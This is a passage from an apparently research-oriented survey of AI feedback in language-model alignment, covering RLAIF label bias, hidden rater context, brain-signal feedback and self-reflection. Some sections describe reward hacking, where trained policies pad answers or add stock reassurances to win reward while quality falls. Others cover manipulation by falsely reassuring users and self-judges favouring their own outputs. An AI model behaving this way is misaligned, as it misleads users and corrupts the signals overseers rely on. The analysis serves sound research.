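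That result supports replacing human raters with models on questions people can answer. It cannot show that a model judges well where people fail, because researchers supplied the answer key. According to Bai and colleagues, the broader hope depends on the supervising model keeping pace with the ability of the model it supervises and remaining aligned with its developers' goals.

Li and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo labelled pairs poorly even where answers were easy to check. They sampled 500 pairs from each main category and had people check the model's labels. The labels were right for 78% of pairs on open questions, but for only 56% in mathematics and 48% on multiple-choice questions, which is no better than chance. The model gave higher scores to detailed and well-presented answers even when they were wrong. Current models are far better at mathematics, so these percentages are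 out of date.

### Why more labels remove noise but not bias

As a rule of thumb, human data has high noise and low bias, while synthetic preference data has low noise and high bias, according to the publisher Manning's summary of Lambert's textbook chapter. Noise means errors that vary from label to label, and bias means errors that go in the same direction each time.

Suppose people prefer a concise answer to a padded one in 60% of pairs, and a developer estimates that share from labels. The standard error, which measures the typical error due to chance, is 4.9 percentage points with 100 human labels and 0.5 points with 10,000. Now suppose an AI labeller prefers the concise answer in only 45% of pairs. An estimate from 10,000 of its labels also has a standard error of 0.5 points, but it will be about 15 points too low.

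The reward model passes the AI labeler's mistake on to the policy. Trained on the human labels, it would score the concise answer higher by ln(0.60/0.40), or 0.41. With the AI labels, that difference becomes ln(0.45/0.55), or −0.20, so the padded answer scores higher and reinforcement learning makes the policy's answers more padded. More AI labels would only make the estimate of this difference more precise, leaving its sign wrong.

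AI labels can be worth buying despite a small bias. Suppose the AI labeller prefers the concise answer in 58% of pairs. At Lee and colleagues' prices, $67 buys 100 human labels or about 1,100 AI labels. The AI labels have a typical error of 2.5 percentage points, including bias, which is about half that of the human labels. But with more than 600 human labels, the chance error falls below 2 points, and no number of AI labels can match that because their 2-point bias remains. AI labels therefore suit the early stages of a project better than the final refinement.

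*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines bias as any difference between the labeller's probability of preferring an answer and the human probability for the same pair. Human labels are unbiased under this definition because they set the standard, but they can still be wrong about quality. When crowdworkers share a mistake, such as rewarding evasive answers, hiring more of them does not remove it.

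Reinforcement learning amplifies mistakes that the labels share. Liu and colleagues point out that a reward model can be accurate on average while training drives the policy towards the answers that the model gets most wrong. More labels reduce the errors that noise leaves for the policy to exploit, but they don't reduce a consistent preference for padding.

### Labels or demonstrations?

A strong model can also write good answers for the policy to imitate, which raises the question of how much its labels add. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) compared the two uses in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*. At the time, many open-source developers fine-tuned their policies on answers from GPT-3.5, then trained them further on labels from the stronger GPT-4.

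Sharma and colleagues reproduced this procedure with several open models. They fine-tuned each one on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of a set of prompts, had GPT-4 label pairs of answers to the other 90%, and trained on the labels with direct preference optimisation. GPT-4 then compared each model's answers to 805 new instructions with those of an older OpenAI model. For most models, training on the labels raised the win rate by more than 10 percentage points.

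The researchers then fine-tuned the same models on GPT-4's answers to all the prompts, without labels. Every model did as well as or better than it had with them. When GPT-4 supplied both the initial answers and the labels, the labels added little or nothing. The same happened when an early version of Claude replaced GPT-4, so the labels had mostly been making up for weak demonstrations.

A simulation with 100 possible actions illustrates one reason. The strong teacher's actions cluster around the 80th percentile of quality, and the weak student's around the 40th. Training the student on half a million labelled pairs of its own actions improves it, but those pairs contain almost no excellent actions to reward, so imitating the teacher works better. Labelling may also cost more than answering, since the judge has to read two answers.

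Sharma and colleagues limit their conclusion to the practice they tested. They do not extend it to human feedback, because people find it easier to recognise a good answer than to write one. They also think AI labels could work well if the labels are accurate and the answers in the training pairs are varied enough. They think cheap labels could be useful for teaching safe behaviour.

The researchers used GPT-4 for both labelling and evaluation to give AI feedback a favourable test, but GPT-4 may also give higher ratings to answers that imitate its own. Lee and colleagues saw improvements with a labeller no larger than the policy, so a difference in model strength cannot explain every gain. A developer whose policy is already the strongest model available has no better teacher model for it to imitate.

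Lee and colleagues asked whether a model's labels can replace human labels, while Sharma and colleagues asked whether labels are the best thing to request from a strong model. AI labels can replace human ones even if it is often better to request something else from the strong model. Lee and colleagues did not test whether their small policy would have learned just as much from summaries written by the large PaLM 2 model.

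### When the reward rises and quality falls

Over-optimisation occurs with both AI and human labels. Bai and colleagues' over-trained policies could include stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in most answers to harmful prompts. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, one policy clearly rejected the idea, then told the user "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are." The reassurance has little to do with the question, but the reward model scored it well, perhaps because it is harmless in itself.

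Li and colleagues observed a more serious decline. They trained a 13-billion-parameter model on labels from GPT-3.5 Turbo, and about 20 annotators judged its answers to 240 prompts in Chinese. The annotators compared each answer with one the model gave before reinforcement learning. They also marked whether each answer was satisfactory, meaning honest, harmless and helpful.

The trained policy won 58% of the comparisons, but its satisfactory answers fell from 151 to 140, and then to 131 with more training. The policy had learned to write longer, better-organised answers, which made good answers more attractive but also introduced more errors. When an annotator asked for the next line of a classical poem, the original policy gave only that line, while the trained policy quoted much of the poem and added an inaccurate explanation.

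Their remedy, *hybrid labelling*, uses known answers for mathematics and multiple-choice questions:

1. The labeller extracts the final result from each answer and checks it against the reference.
2. Every correct answer beats every wrong one, and two wrong answers tie, so that pair has no effect on the reward model.
3. The labeller compares the reasoning of the correct answers only.

This raised label accuracy to 80% in mathematics and 82% on multiple-choice questions. The new policy gave 156 satisfactory answers and won 57% of its comparisons with the original.

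A gain of five answers out of 240 could easily be chance, but standard tests also point to a real difference between the two methods. After 360 training steps, the average score on four tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming had fallen from 47.3 to 39.4 with ordinary AI labels but was still 47.3 with hybrid ones. Scores on the mathematics test, however, improved somewhat with ordinary labels and not with hybrid ones. With longer training, both policies got worse while their rewards kept rising.

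Li and colleagues' study shows that evaluators can prefer a policy's answers even when more of those answers fail. Win rates alone, including those in Lee and colleagues' comparison, would not reveal a rise in failures. Li and colleagues expected that using GPT-4 as the labeller would only partly solve the problem. They did not train a policy on human labels, so their study cannot show that people would have done better.

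*Training Ethical Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback* (Duarte-Vasquez, Thapa and colleagues, 2026), a small study that trained models to classify moral scenarios, reports an even sharper reversal. On questions about virtue ethics, supervised fine-tuning raised accuracy from 55% to 79%, but reinforcement learning brought it back to about 56%. This happened both with a reward model trained on labels from Google's Gemini and with a language model that scored the answers directly. The researchers found that both gave low scores even to well-reasoned answers, and they suspect that the policy got higher scores by returning to generic text.

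The fault may lie more in this set-up than in AI labels themselves. The reward model had only 410 million parameters. Its test counted Gemini's text as the better answer and text from the older Llama 2 as the worse one, so a reward model that had only learned to tell the two models' text apart would have passed.

### Correcting many AI labels with a few human ones

Several methods from 2026 treat AI labels as a biased measurement and use a small trusted set to correct it. The basic version, called prediction-powered inference, labels a few pairs twice, once by a person and once by the model:

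corrected estimate = average of the AI labels + average of (human label − AI label)

The first average covers a large set that only the model labelled, and the second covers the small set. In the earlier example, the concise answer wins in 45% of the 10,000 AI labels. If it wins 15 points more often under human labels than under AI labels on 400 further pairs, the corrected estimate is 60%.

The correction removes the bias on average, but it may save very little human work. If the model disagrees with people on 25% of the pairs, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 2.44 points. The 400 human labels alone would give 2.45, so the 10,000 AI labels add almost nothing. If they disagree on only 15% of pairs, the standard error falls to 1.85 points, which would otherwise take about 700 human labels.

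A refinement of the method gives the AI labels less weight when they are less informative. When AI and human labels disagree on a quarter of pairs, the best weight is about one half, and the 400 human labels become as useful as about 550 would be alone. But developers have to estimate the weight from the same small trusted set. *ABC-Align* (2026) cites a finding by Mani and colleagues that the refined method can do worse than human labels alone unless the AI labels track them closely enough.

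*ABC-Align* also cites a 2025 proof of a more general limit. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, an unbiased correction can cut the number of trusted labels needed by at most half, however many AI labels the developer adds. This limit matters most for the strongest models, whose developers have no better model to use as a judge.

Within such limits, correction appears to work. In its own experiments, *ABC-Align* outperformed rival methods at every share of trusted labels, and its lead was widest when those labels were scarcest. *DeDPO* (2026) applies a similar correction to direct preference optimisation for image-generation models. Models trained this way clearly beat those trained on uncorrected AI labels, and matched or exceeded those trained entirely on human labels.

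## What a preference label leaves out about the person behind it

Correcting AI labels with human ones helps only if the human labels show what people want. But a label records a choice, and a person can make the same choice because of a true belief, a false one or a passing mood. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) mentions someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A program that predicts this person's behaviour well can still be wrong about what they value.

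Evans and colleagues wrote a program that infers a person's preferences, beliefs and weaknesses together. In one of their cases, a simulated person takes a long route to a vegetarian café. The person may be avoiding a tempting doughnut shop on the short route, or may have set out for a noodle shop without knowing that it is closed. In another case, the person eats doughnuts twice and goes to the café once. The program, which allows for temptation, gives a 0.59 probability that the person prefers the café. A program that ignores temptation infers a preference for doughnuts. Both analyses use the same choices, so the difference comes from what each program assumes about how people go wrong.

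### One label, two reasons

Suppose a user asks about a mole that has not changed in years. Answer A explains that such moles are usually harmless, and answer B says the mole is probably cancer. Two raters give the same label, preferring A, but one prefers it because it is correct and the other because it is reassuring.

Suppose the reward model gives an answer w_c points for being correct and w_r points for being reassuring. If raters choose A over B 90% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula requires a score gap of ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.2, so w_c + w_r = 2.2. The labels do not determine how to divide the 2.2 points between the two qualities.

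The division of points between correctness and reassurance starts to matter when another user describes a mole that has grown and begun to bleed. Answer C says to see a doctor this week, which is correct but not reassuring. Answer D says there is nothing to worry about. The gap between their scores is w_c − w_r. The reward model predicts that 90% of raters will choose C if correctness earned all the points, but only 10% if reassurance did, even though both versions fit the earlier labels equally well.

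Collecting labels on C and D helps, but it does not reveal the raters' reasons. If raters split evenly between the two answers, the reward model gives both the same score, even though no rater thinks they are equally good.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls this problem *hidden context*, meaning information that affects the labels but never reaches the reward model. The paper writes a rater's valuation as u(a, z), where a is the answer and z is the hidden context, such as the rater's identity, mood or criterion. The reward model receives only a, so it has to combine the different values of z. The paper proves that, with unlimited labels on randomly chosen pairs, the model ranks answers by their *Borda count*, the average probability that raters prefer an answer to the alternatives.

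Adding new answers can reverse a reward model's ranking of two existing ones, even if no rater changes their mind about those two. Suppose C is correct but alarming, D is comforting but incorrect, and 60% of raters judge only by comfort while 40% judge only by accuracy. If they compare only C and D, D wins 60% of the time. If two more correct answers are added, each more alarming than C, the raters who want comfort rank D first and C second. The raters who want accuracy rank D last and choose at random among the other three. D still beats every rival 60% of the time, but C now wins 67% of its comparisons on average, so the reward model ranks C above D.

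Siththaranjan and colleagues address this problem by predicting a spread of scores for each answer instead of a single score, since a wide spread can reveal that some unseen factor divides the raters. They tested this on human labels from Anthropic, where some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The method detected the conflict without information about the two sets of instructions. Penalising answers with a wide spread also made the reward model much less likely to favour harmful answers to prompts designed to get around an assistant's safeguards.

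A spread in preference labels shows that raters differ, but not which rater holds which view. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) notes that a rater's context persists from one label to the next, and that averaging over it loses this information. If developers record who wrote each label, they can see when the same person chose the comforting answer every time, but they still have to guess why.

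### Mistaken beliefs about the answer

Raters sometimes want the right thing but misjudge what they see, as with the robot hand that only seemed to grasp a ball. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes crediting the approval to what the rater believed had happened. If the rater thought the hand was holding the ball, the approval counts in favor of grasping, and merely blocking the view gets no credit.

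In their model, the rater values an outcome by adding up its features:

rating = Σ (believed strength of the feature) × (value of the feature)

The same feature values, combined with the features' actual strengths, give the behaviour's true value. If a developer knows what the rater believed, each rating gives an equation in which the feature values are the unknowns. A rating of an answer that the rater considers both correct and reassuring gives one equation with two unknowns, which isn't enough to determine either value. A second rating, of an answer the rater considers correct but not reassuring, gives the value of correctness, and the first rating then gives the value of reassurance. Lang and Forré prove more generally that the ambiguity disappears when the beliefs behind the ratings linearly span every combination of features that can occur.

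It is hard to know what the rater believed. Nobody has a complete list of the features people use, and Lang and Forré suggest adapting large AI models to represent them, but have not tested this. If it worked, interpreting human feedback would depend on a model.

### A rater whose state changes while reading

A rater's reaction can also change in the middle of an answer. Someone who reads the word "cancer" in the first sentence may be too anxious to appreciate the careful advice in the third. Kausik, Mutti and colleagues (2024), in *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF*, add this kind of change to the standard model. At step h, the policy has produced the text s_h and writes the next token a_h. The rater is in a hidden state u_h, such as amusement, frustration or a degree of confidence that the text is getting somewhere:

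u_h ~ w_h(everything before step h, s_h, a_h)

reward at step h = r_h(s_h, u_h, a_h)

The function w_h gives the probability of each hidden state and can depend on the rater's earlier states as well as the text. The learning algorithm receives neither the hidden state nor the reward, only feedback at certain steps, which is either a verdict such as "satisfied" or a comparison with another text. Nobody has to measure the rater's mood, but the rater may have to give a verdict after each paragraph, rather than only once at the end as in ordinary RLHF.

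Kausik and colleagues measure success by *regret*, the total reward lost over T rounds by not using the best policy from the start. For one of their algorithms, regret grows roughly in proportion to √T, so quadrupling the number of rounds roughly halves the average loss per round. A simpler approach treats every possible history as a separate situation, and the number of histories grows exponentially with the length of the text.

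Frequent feedback can greatly reduce the number of tries a learner needs. Kausik and colleagues give the example of a six-digit combination lock that clicks whenever the digits so far are right. A person who hears every click needs at most 60 tries, while someone who learns only whether the whole combination works may need a million. They prove that a learning algorithm can gain in the same way, but only if feedback arrives at every step and each hidden state builds on the previous one. Their own √T algorithm doesn't gain this advantage, but an existing algorithm that learns the value of actions directly can.

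In one constructed case, a policy that ignores the past always falls at least a quarter short of the best possible reward. This is less of a concern for language models, which already take the preceding text into account.

For their guarantees, Kausik and colleagues assume that the visible text fully determines the hidden state. Two raters who read the same answer are then in the same state, which rules out a rater who was anxious before starting to read. The more general definition allows for chance differences between raters, but the policy is still judged by its average reward across them. The framework therefore describes how a text affects a typical reader better than it describes how readers differ. It is also purely theoretical, with no experiments on people.

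### Learning from brain signals

Another idea is to measure the rater's state directly. In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) suggest training AI systems to infer what people value from their neural states as well as their behaviour. They wanted to find out whether this gives a better picture of people's goals, and how accurately such systems could predict behaviour. They describe the proposal in a few sentences and did not test it.

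Since then, other researchers have tried parts of the idea. For *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (2025), Santaniello, Russell and colleagues recruited 25 people to watch or control a simulated robot and two video games. A headband shone infrared light into the front of the brain to track blood flow. A classifier used these recordings to distinguish good from poor play, with an average F1 score (which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms) of 67%. With three levels of play, the score fell to 46%. Classifiers worked poorly on a new person until the researchers recalibrated them with some of that person's data.

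*An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (Santaniello, Brower and colleagues, 2026) then used brain recordings from 21 people to train a simulated robot. The robot learned faster when the signal adjusted its estimates of how valuable each action was, but adding the signal to the reward made little or no difference. The classifier's training labels described how good the robot's action was, not what the person thought of it. The experiment shows that brain signals can help a robot learn a task with a known goal, which is easier than discovering what someone wants.

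In *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring preferences. Ten people looked at AI-generated images and pressed a button to say whether they were satisfied, while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity. The best classifier predicted the answer from the recordings with about 81% accuracy, after the researchers had discarded trials in which people changed their rating. When the classifier predicted dissatisfaction, the system rewrote the image prompt and tried again, without changing the model's weights. This could help people who cannot speak or type. However, the classifier predicts only the button press and not the reason for it, so both raters in the mole example would register as satisfied.

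More detailed recordings might separate them, but a brain recording may also reveal things people did not intend to share, whereas they can decline to state a preference. Mitelut and colleagues cite brain-scanning studies that did better than chance at predicting simple choices, and even whether someone would find a picture pleasing, several seconds in advance.

Rewarding an AI for keeping a person's brain calm also risks manipulation, because the AI can earn the reward by falsely reassuring them about a bleeding mole. Mitelut and colleagues mainly argue that a system built to satisfy people's intentions will tend to change those intentions. In one of their simulations, an AI nudged the values of a simulated person's options by 1/200 the size of the random fluctuations already affecting those values, and the person increasingly settled on a single option.

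### What an AI labeller can know about a user

An AI labeller predicts a choice from text. It has no health worries of its own, such as a suspicious mole, and its answer doesn't depend on a human rater's mood at the time of labelling. Anything it has learned about frightened readers comes from people's writing and choices.

One advantage of an AI labeller is that developers can write the missing context into its prompt. They can ask for separate labels on accuracy and reassurance, two qualities that a single human label mixes together. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions assistant whose mostly well-off customers vote against information on Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. A reward model trained on their votes would train the assistant to leave the grants out. If developers state in the prompt that a user has little money, the AI labeller can choose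 the answer that mentions the grants.

In *Mind2Dialogue*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show how much such information can help. They simulated users with changing beliefs, goals and moods, and let an assistant see these hidden states while it wrote its answers. Other models then learned to imitate the answers without seeing the states. Three small open models improved by 26.6 to 40.9 percentage points on a test of whether their answers followed a user's preferences. Two of them also got better at reasoning about beliefs and actions, but the third got worse on one of the two benchmarks. The models learned by imitation rather than from preference labels, though a labeller could use the same information. The larger limitation is that the simulator invented the states, so the assistant never had to work out what a real person was thinking.

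Inference is much less reliable with real people. In *RealCompanion*, Behnam, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 27,218 messages between ten people and an AI companion, with some of the conversations spanning almost four months. Three AI systems read each person's history and described how that person thinks, feels and decides. Their descriptions reached an F1 score of 0.71 against reference descriptions that models had drafted and people had audited. The systems found much of what each person had revealed, but also attributed things to people that those people had never revealed.

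The models were also poor at judging when something a person had said earlier was relevant. In a random sample, only 3.4% of messages depended on anything outside the current thread, and Behnam and colleagues tested detectors that barely beat chance at identifying them. When the researchers relabelled the earlier messages as "memories", models mentioned them more often, by 10 to 14 percentage points, including in replies where they were irrelevant.

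High scores on tests of reasoning about other minds can mislead too. Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, found that simple shortcuts solve four of eight popular datasets. In one of these, the model must say where one character thinks another thinks an object is, sometimes with four layers of belief. A rule based on where the object was when one character left the scene gets 95% of the answers right. On datasets without such shortcuts, reinforcement learning with written reasoning beat supervised fine-tuning by 6 points on stories but by only about 2 on conversations, which are closer to what a labeller reads.

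Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, reports that most researchers remain sceptical of language models' ability to understand other minds, although some of the supporting studies tested models as old as GPT-4o. *Belief in the Machine* (2024) found that when a user said "I believe" something false, models of that time often treated the statement as an error to correct rather than as a fact about the user. A model that does this when labelling preferences can judge whether an answer is true but may overlook whether it addresses the user's misunderstanding.

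Developers can avoid some of this guesswork by giving the labeller only what users have said about themselves. But Behnam and colleagues' participants talked about their families, health and worries, and almost never mentioned the facts a census records. A labeller for the college assistant might therefore still have to guess a student's income. If its guesses tend to be too high, its labels will consistently count against the grants, and collecting more of them will not correct the mistake.

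## Self-reflection as critique, revision and self-judging

In *self-reflection*, as the term is used here, a model writes an assessment of its own answer, and the assessment changes what the model says next or what it learns. The assessment does not have to be correct, and the model does not have to know how it arrived at the answer. When a model assesses its own answer, the answer is usually just text in its prompt, which any other judge could read.

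*From Emergence to Control* (2025) similarly defines self-reflection as the ability to revisit, evaluate and revise earlier outputs. It cites reports that this behaviour emerges when developers train models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Reflection is associated with more accurate reasoning, but it also makes answers longer and slower. Developers can also build reflection into training deliberately, as in Constitutional AI, the best-known example.

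### Critique and revision in Constitutional AI

Before the labelling stage of Constitutional AI came a supervised stage, in which a model criticised and rewrote its own answers. Bai and colleagues started with an assistant that they had trained only to be helpful, so it often complied with harmful requests. In their example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the assistant recommends an invented app called VeryEasyHack. The procedure then has three steps:

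1. A fixed instruction asks the model how its answer is harmful, unethical, dangerous or illegal. The model writes that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be against the law.
2. Another instruction asks for a new answer without the harmful content. The model now advises strongly against hacking and warns of legal trouble.
3. The researchers discard the critique and the first answer, and attach the revised answer directly to the user's question.

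The result has the same form as the original exchange, so the model can criticise and revise it again. Bai and colleagues ran four rounds for each prompt, drawing a principle from the constitution at random for each round, and produced about 731,000 revisions in all. The model sometimes wrote a critique when it should have written a revision, but showing it a few worked examples first helped.

The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions from all four rounds. To keep it helpful, they added two of the original assistant's answers to each of 135,296 ordinary prompts. The original assistant does the reflecting, when it produces the revisions. The new model trains on the revised answers without the critiques, so it learns to give straight away the kind of answer that the original assistant reached only after criticism.

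The first revision usually removed most of the harmful content, and later ones made smaller changes. A reward model trained on human harmlessness labels gave higher scores after every round, although Bai and colleagues warn that high scores are less reliable. Helpfulness, scored separately, fell. The fine-tuned model was less harmful than the assistant whose revisions it had learned from, but more harmful than a model trained with human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. It was also less helpful than either model, so reinforcement learning had much to improve.

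### Useful critiques that are wrong

Bai and colleagues also tested whether the critiques were necessary. They asked the model to revise its response without critiquing it first, and scored both kinds of revision with the same reward model. Revisions that followed a critique were more harmless with small models, but the critique made almost no difference with large ones.

The researchers read samples from their largest model, which has 52 billion parameters, and found many of its critiques inaccurate or overstated. The revisions were still generally less harmful than the original answers. In one sample, a user asks how to steal from a grocery store, and the assistant offers tips. The first revision replaces the tips with advice about food banks and assistance programmes. In its second critique, the model calls this answer perfect but still rewrites it slightly.

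The third critique is that the assistant should point out that theft is illegal, which the answer already does. The fourth is that mentioning illegality may be too intense for young children, although nobody has mentioned children. The model then removes the reference to the law, contrary to the third critique. Every revised answer discourages theft, despite the errors in these two critiques.

One plausible explanation is that the instruction to revise already specifies an answer without harmful or illegal content, and a large model can follow it without a critique. A small model may need the critique to put relevant words, such as "privacy" or "crime", into its context, which even an inaccurate critique can do.

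A reflection can therefore be useful without being true. Bai and colleagues kept critiques in their main procedure because they thought these might make the model's reasoning more transparent. Their own test gives some reason to doubt this; if a large model writes much the same revision without a critique, the critique may reveal little about why the answer changed.

### Is judging easier than answering?

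A model can also reflect by giving its own answers a verdict or score, which then becomes the reward. *Self-judging* is RLAIF in which the AI labeller is the policy itself or a copy of it. It assumes that judging an answer is easier than producing one, just as a person who cannot write a good mystery story may still recognise one.

Suppose a policy answers 30% of questions correctly. When it judges its own answers, it approves 80% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Of every 100 answers, it approves 24 correct ones and 28 wrong ones, so 46% of the approved answers are correct. Training on those answers should raise the policy's accuracy above 30%, even though it makes many mistakes as a judge. If it approved correct and wrong answers at the same rate, only 30% of the approved answers would be correct, and the policy would learn nothing about correctness from them.

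Pang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Self-Improvement by Reinforcement Learning Contemplation*, tested the premise with three sizes of Google's FLAN-T5 model. Each model had to write a sentence about an everyday scene using given words, such as "dog", "frisbee", "catch" and "throw", and then judge whether the generated text met the requirement. The smallest model got 27% of its sentences and 42% of its judgments right. The middle one got 39% and 54%, and the largest got 60% and 66%.

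These numbers are weak evidence for Pang and colleagues' conclusion that judging is easier. A verdict has only two possible values, so random guessing would be right half the time. If the verdicts covered the same sentences, a judge that rejected everything would have been right 73% of the time for the smallest model and 61% for the middle one. Only the largest model's verdicts were more accurate than rejecting everything. Pang and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and note that the accuracy of the verdicts depends on the quality of the text being judged.

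Pang and colleagues' training experiment is more convincing. In *reinforcement learning contemplation*, the model being trained answers a question, and a frozen copy of the starting model grades the answer. The reward is 1 for an answer graded correct and 0 for one graded incorrect, or a score from 1 to 10 for tasks such as summarising. They trained a 780-million-parameter model separately on each of 12 reasoning tasks, without giving it any correct answers. Average accuracy rose from 31.2% to 37.1%.

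Reinforcement learning with the true answers averaged 43.9%, so training on the model's own verdicts achieved slightly less than half of that gain. Choosing the most common of 40 sampled answers, without any training, reached 35.5%. When the same untrained model instead criticised and revised its answers, accuracy fell to 25.5%. At this size, the model judged answers well enough to supply a reward but not well enough to correct individual answers.

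The improvement also depended on the task. When the researchers trained one model on five tasks and tested it on five others, average accuracy rose by only 0.8 points. They kept the judge frozen so the reward would stay stable, and left open how well a model would judge if training also changed the judge.

### Labellers no stronger than the policy

Lee and colleagues tested much larger models and had people evaluate the results. They repeated their summarization experiment with a labeller the same size as the policy, the smallest PaLM 2 model. People preferred the resulting policy to the baseline 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the policy trained with the larger labeller. The difference was not statistically significant.

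This was not quite self-judging, because the labeller had been trained to follow general instructions, while the policy started from a version fine-tuned on Reddit summaries. But for helpful dialogue, the labeller and the starting policy were exactly the same model. The labeller scored answers directly during training, without a separate reward model, and people preferred the trained policy to the starting policy 66% of the time.

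Direct scoring also improved the summaries. The policy trained this way won 74% of its comparisons with the baseline and 60% of those with the policy whose reward model had learned from the same small labeller. These win rates are not adjusted for length. Lee and colleagues suggest that a reward model loses some information when it learns to imitate the labeller, and that it goes out of date as the policy changes.

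The small labeller agreed with people on only 62.7% of summary pairs, but such labels can still help. If 100 independent labels addressed the same question, each with a 62.7% chance of being right, the majority would be right more than 99% of the time. However, a model's errors are not independent, and in self-judging the policy may make the same errors as the judge.

### Rewarding the reflection itself

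The methods above use reflection to improve answers or reward them, while later methods try to make the reflection itself more useful. In 2024, researchers used reflection to search for better training examples. The policy wrote several answers to a prompt, and a feedback model criticised and graded them on criteria such as factuality and logic. The policy then rewrote the most promising answer several times using the feedback. The best answers, original or rewritten, became the preferred examples in direct preference optimisation. On mathematics problems, the feedback model distinguished correct from incorrect solutions well when it also had a reference solution.

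*Reflect, Retry, Reward* (Bensal, Jamil and colleagues, 2025) rewards only a model's reflection on its failed attempt. The model attempts a task, and a program checks the result. If the attempt fails, the model is told so and asked for a short explanation that will help it do better next time. It then tries again with the explanation in its context. If the second attempt succeeds, training makes the words of the explanation more probable but does not reward the words of the answer. The goal was to teach the model to reflect in general, rather than to solve one kind of task.

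Bensal and colleagues used two tasks. In the first, the model had to choose the right software function for a request and fill in its parameters. In the second, it had to combine three or four numbers to reach a target, such as making 76 from 4, 73, 4 and 23 by calculating (4 × 23 − 73) × 4. The table shows how often several versions of Alibaba's Qwen models succeeded. The second-try figures include tasks the model already solved on its first try. The researchers did not train the 72-billion-parameter models.

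| Model and task | Untrained, first try | Untrained, second try | Trained, first try | Trained, second try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B, function calls | 66.4% | 69.4% | 72.2% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2 72B, function calls | 73.7% | 76.6% | – | – |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, arithmetic | 6.0% | 10.2% | 34.9% | 45.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, arithmetic | 31.7% | 38.0% | 41.6% | 50.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, arithmetic | 45.2% | 49.9% | – | – |

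With training and a second try, the 7B models slightly outperformed untrained models ten times their size. Scores on four general benchmarks mostly changed by less than one point. The reflections also became shorter and clearer. However, the method needs a model with some initial ability. The smallest models tested could barely do the tasks or reflect on them, and one 3B model never learned to correct its function calls.

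Most of the improvement was in the models' first tries, before any reflection. Across the four models trained on function calls, first-try accuracy rose by an average of 7.8 points, while the benefit of reflecting and trying again grew only from 3.5 to 4.7 points. For the six models trained on arithmetic, first-try accuracy rose by 12.3 points, and the benefit of reflection grew from 4.8 to 8.6. Bensal and colleagues suspect that learning to write better reflections improved the models' reasoning more generally. The main results compare trained models only with untrained ones, so they do not show whether rewarding correct answers directly would have worked as well.

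The program that checks the answers also does the hardest part of self-reflection: it detects the mistake. Bensal and colleagues cite earlier findings that models cannot reliably identify their own errors without access to the ground truth, and that reflection can make answers to easy questions worse. Their method avoids these problems by asking for a reflection only after a confirmed failure. It doesn't check whether the reflection is correct, so one that misidentifies the mistake still earns the reward if the next attempt succeeds. The researchers use "introspection" as another name for self-reflection, but the reward doesn't depend on what happened inside the model.

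*Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (2026) applies a similar reward to lessons meant for future tasks. One model reads the record of a batch of tasks and writes new instructions for the model that performs the tasks. The reward is that model's average score when it repeats the batch with the new instructions. Replaying old tasks makes the reward easy to calculate, but it could favour instructions that suit those tasks too closely. The first model's prompt therefore explicitly asks for instructions that will help with future tasks.

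Training can also erode the ability to reflect. *R$^3$L* (2026) describes a method in which a model reflects on an attempt and then retries. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the retry earned a higher reward 73.9% of the time in simulated household tasks, but only 36.5% of the time in simulated online shopping. To preserve the skill, the method also fine-tunes the model on successful corrections. *R$^3$L* reports that models trained with comparable methods that lack this step lost some of their ability to reflect.

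### Reflection without a written critique

*InSPO* (Li, Lan and Qi, 2025) uses "self-reflection" in a quite different sense. During training, the model receives the rival answer while it learns how probable each answer should be, but it writes no critique and gives no verdict. ICLR lists the paper for 2026 as *Unlocking Intrinsic Self-Reflection for LLM Preference Policy Optimization*.

Ordinary direct preference optimisation trains the policy π to raise the probability of the preferred answer A and lower that of the rejected answer B, relative to a reference model. InSPO changes what the policy sees. It makes the loss −ln σ(m) small, where

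m = β · ( ln[π(A | x, B) / π_ref(A | x)] − ln[π(B | x, A) / π_ref(B | x)] )

The policy's probability for each answer, A or B, now depends on the other answer as well as the prompt x. The reference model π_ref is still given only the prompt. The idea is that people's preferences often depend on the alternatives, so a policy that has the alternative can learn more from each comparison. The best policy of this kind is provably at least as good as the best policy that uses only the prompt. The two are equally good if a single score for each answer explains the preferences, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes.

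However, the proof does not directly cover the deployed model, which receives no rival answer. The researchers expect the benefit to carry over because the same weights produce the answer with or without one. Their experiments partly support this. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, adding the rival answer raised the win rate from 16.3% to 23.9% for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and from 32.6% to 35.3% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. On another benchmark, which corrects for length, the Mistral model gained 3.1 points and the Llama model gained nothing. Training took about a fifth longer.

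InSPO uses the term "self-reflection" very loosely, since the trained model need not assess anything it has written. Still, comparing two answers may well be a useful way to learn.

### A preference for one's own writing

One danger of self-judging is that a model may favour its own style. According to *Breaking the Mirror* (2025), Panickssery and colleagues showed in 2024 that leading models can recognise their own outputs and tend to favour them. Models that were better at recognising their outputs showed a stronger bias, and fine-tuning could increase both recognition and bias.

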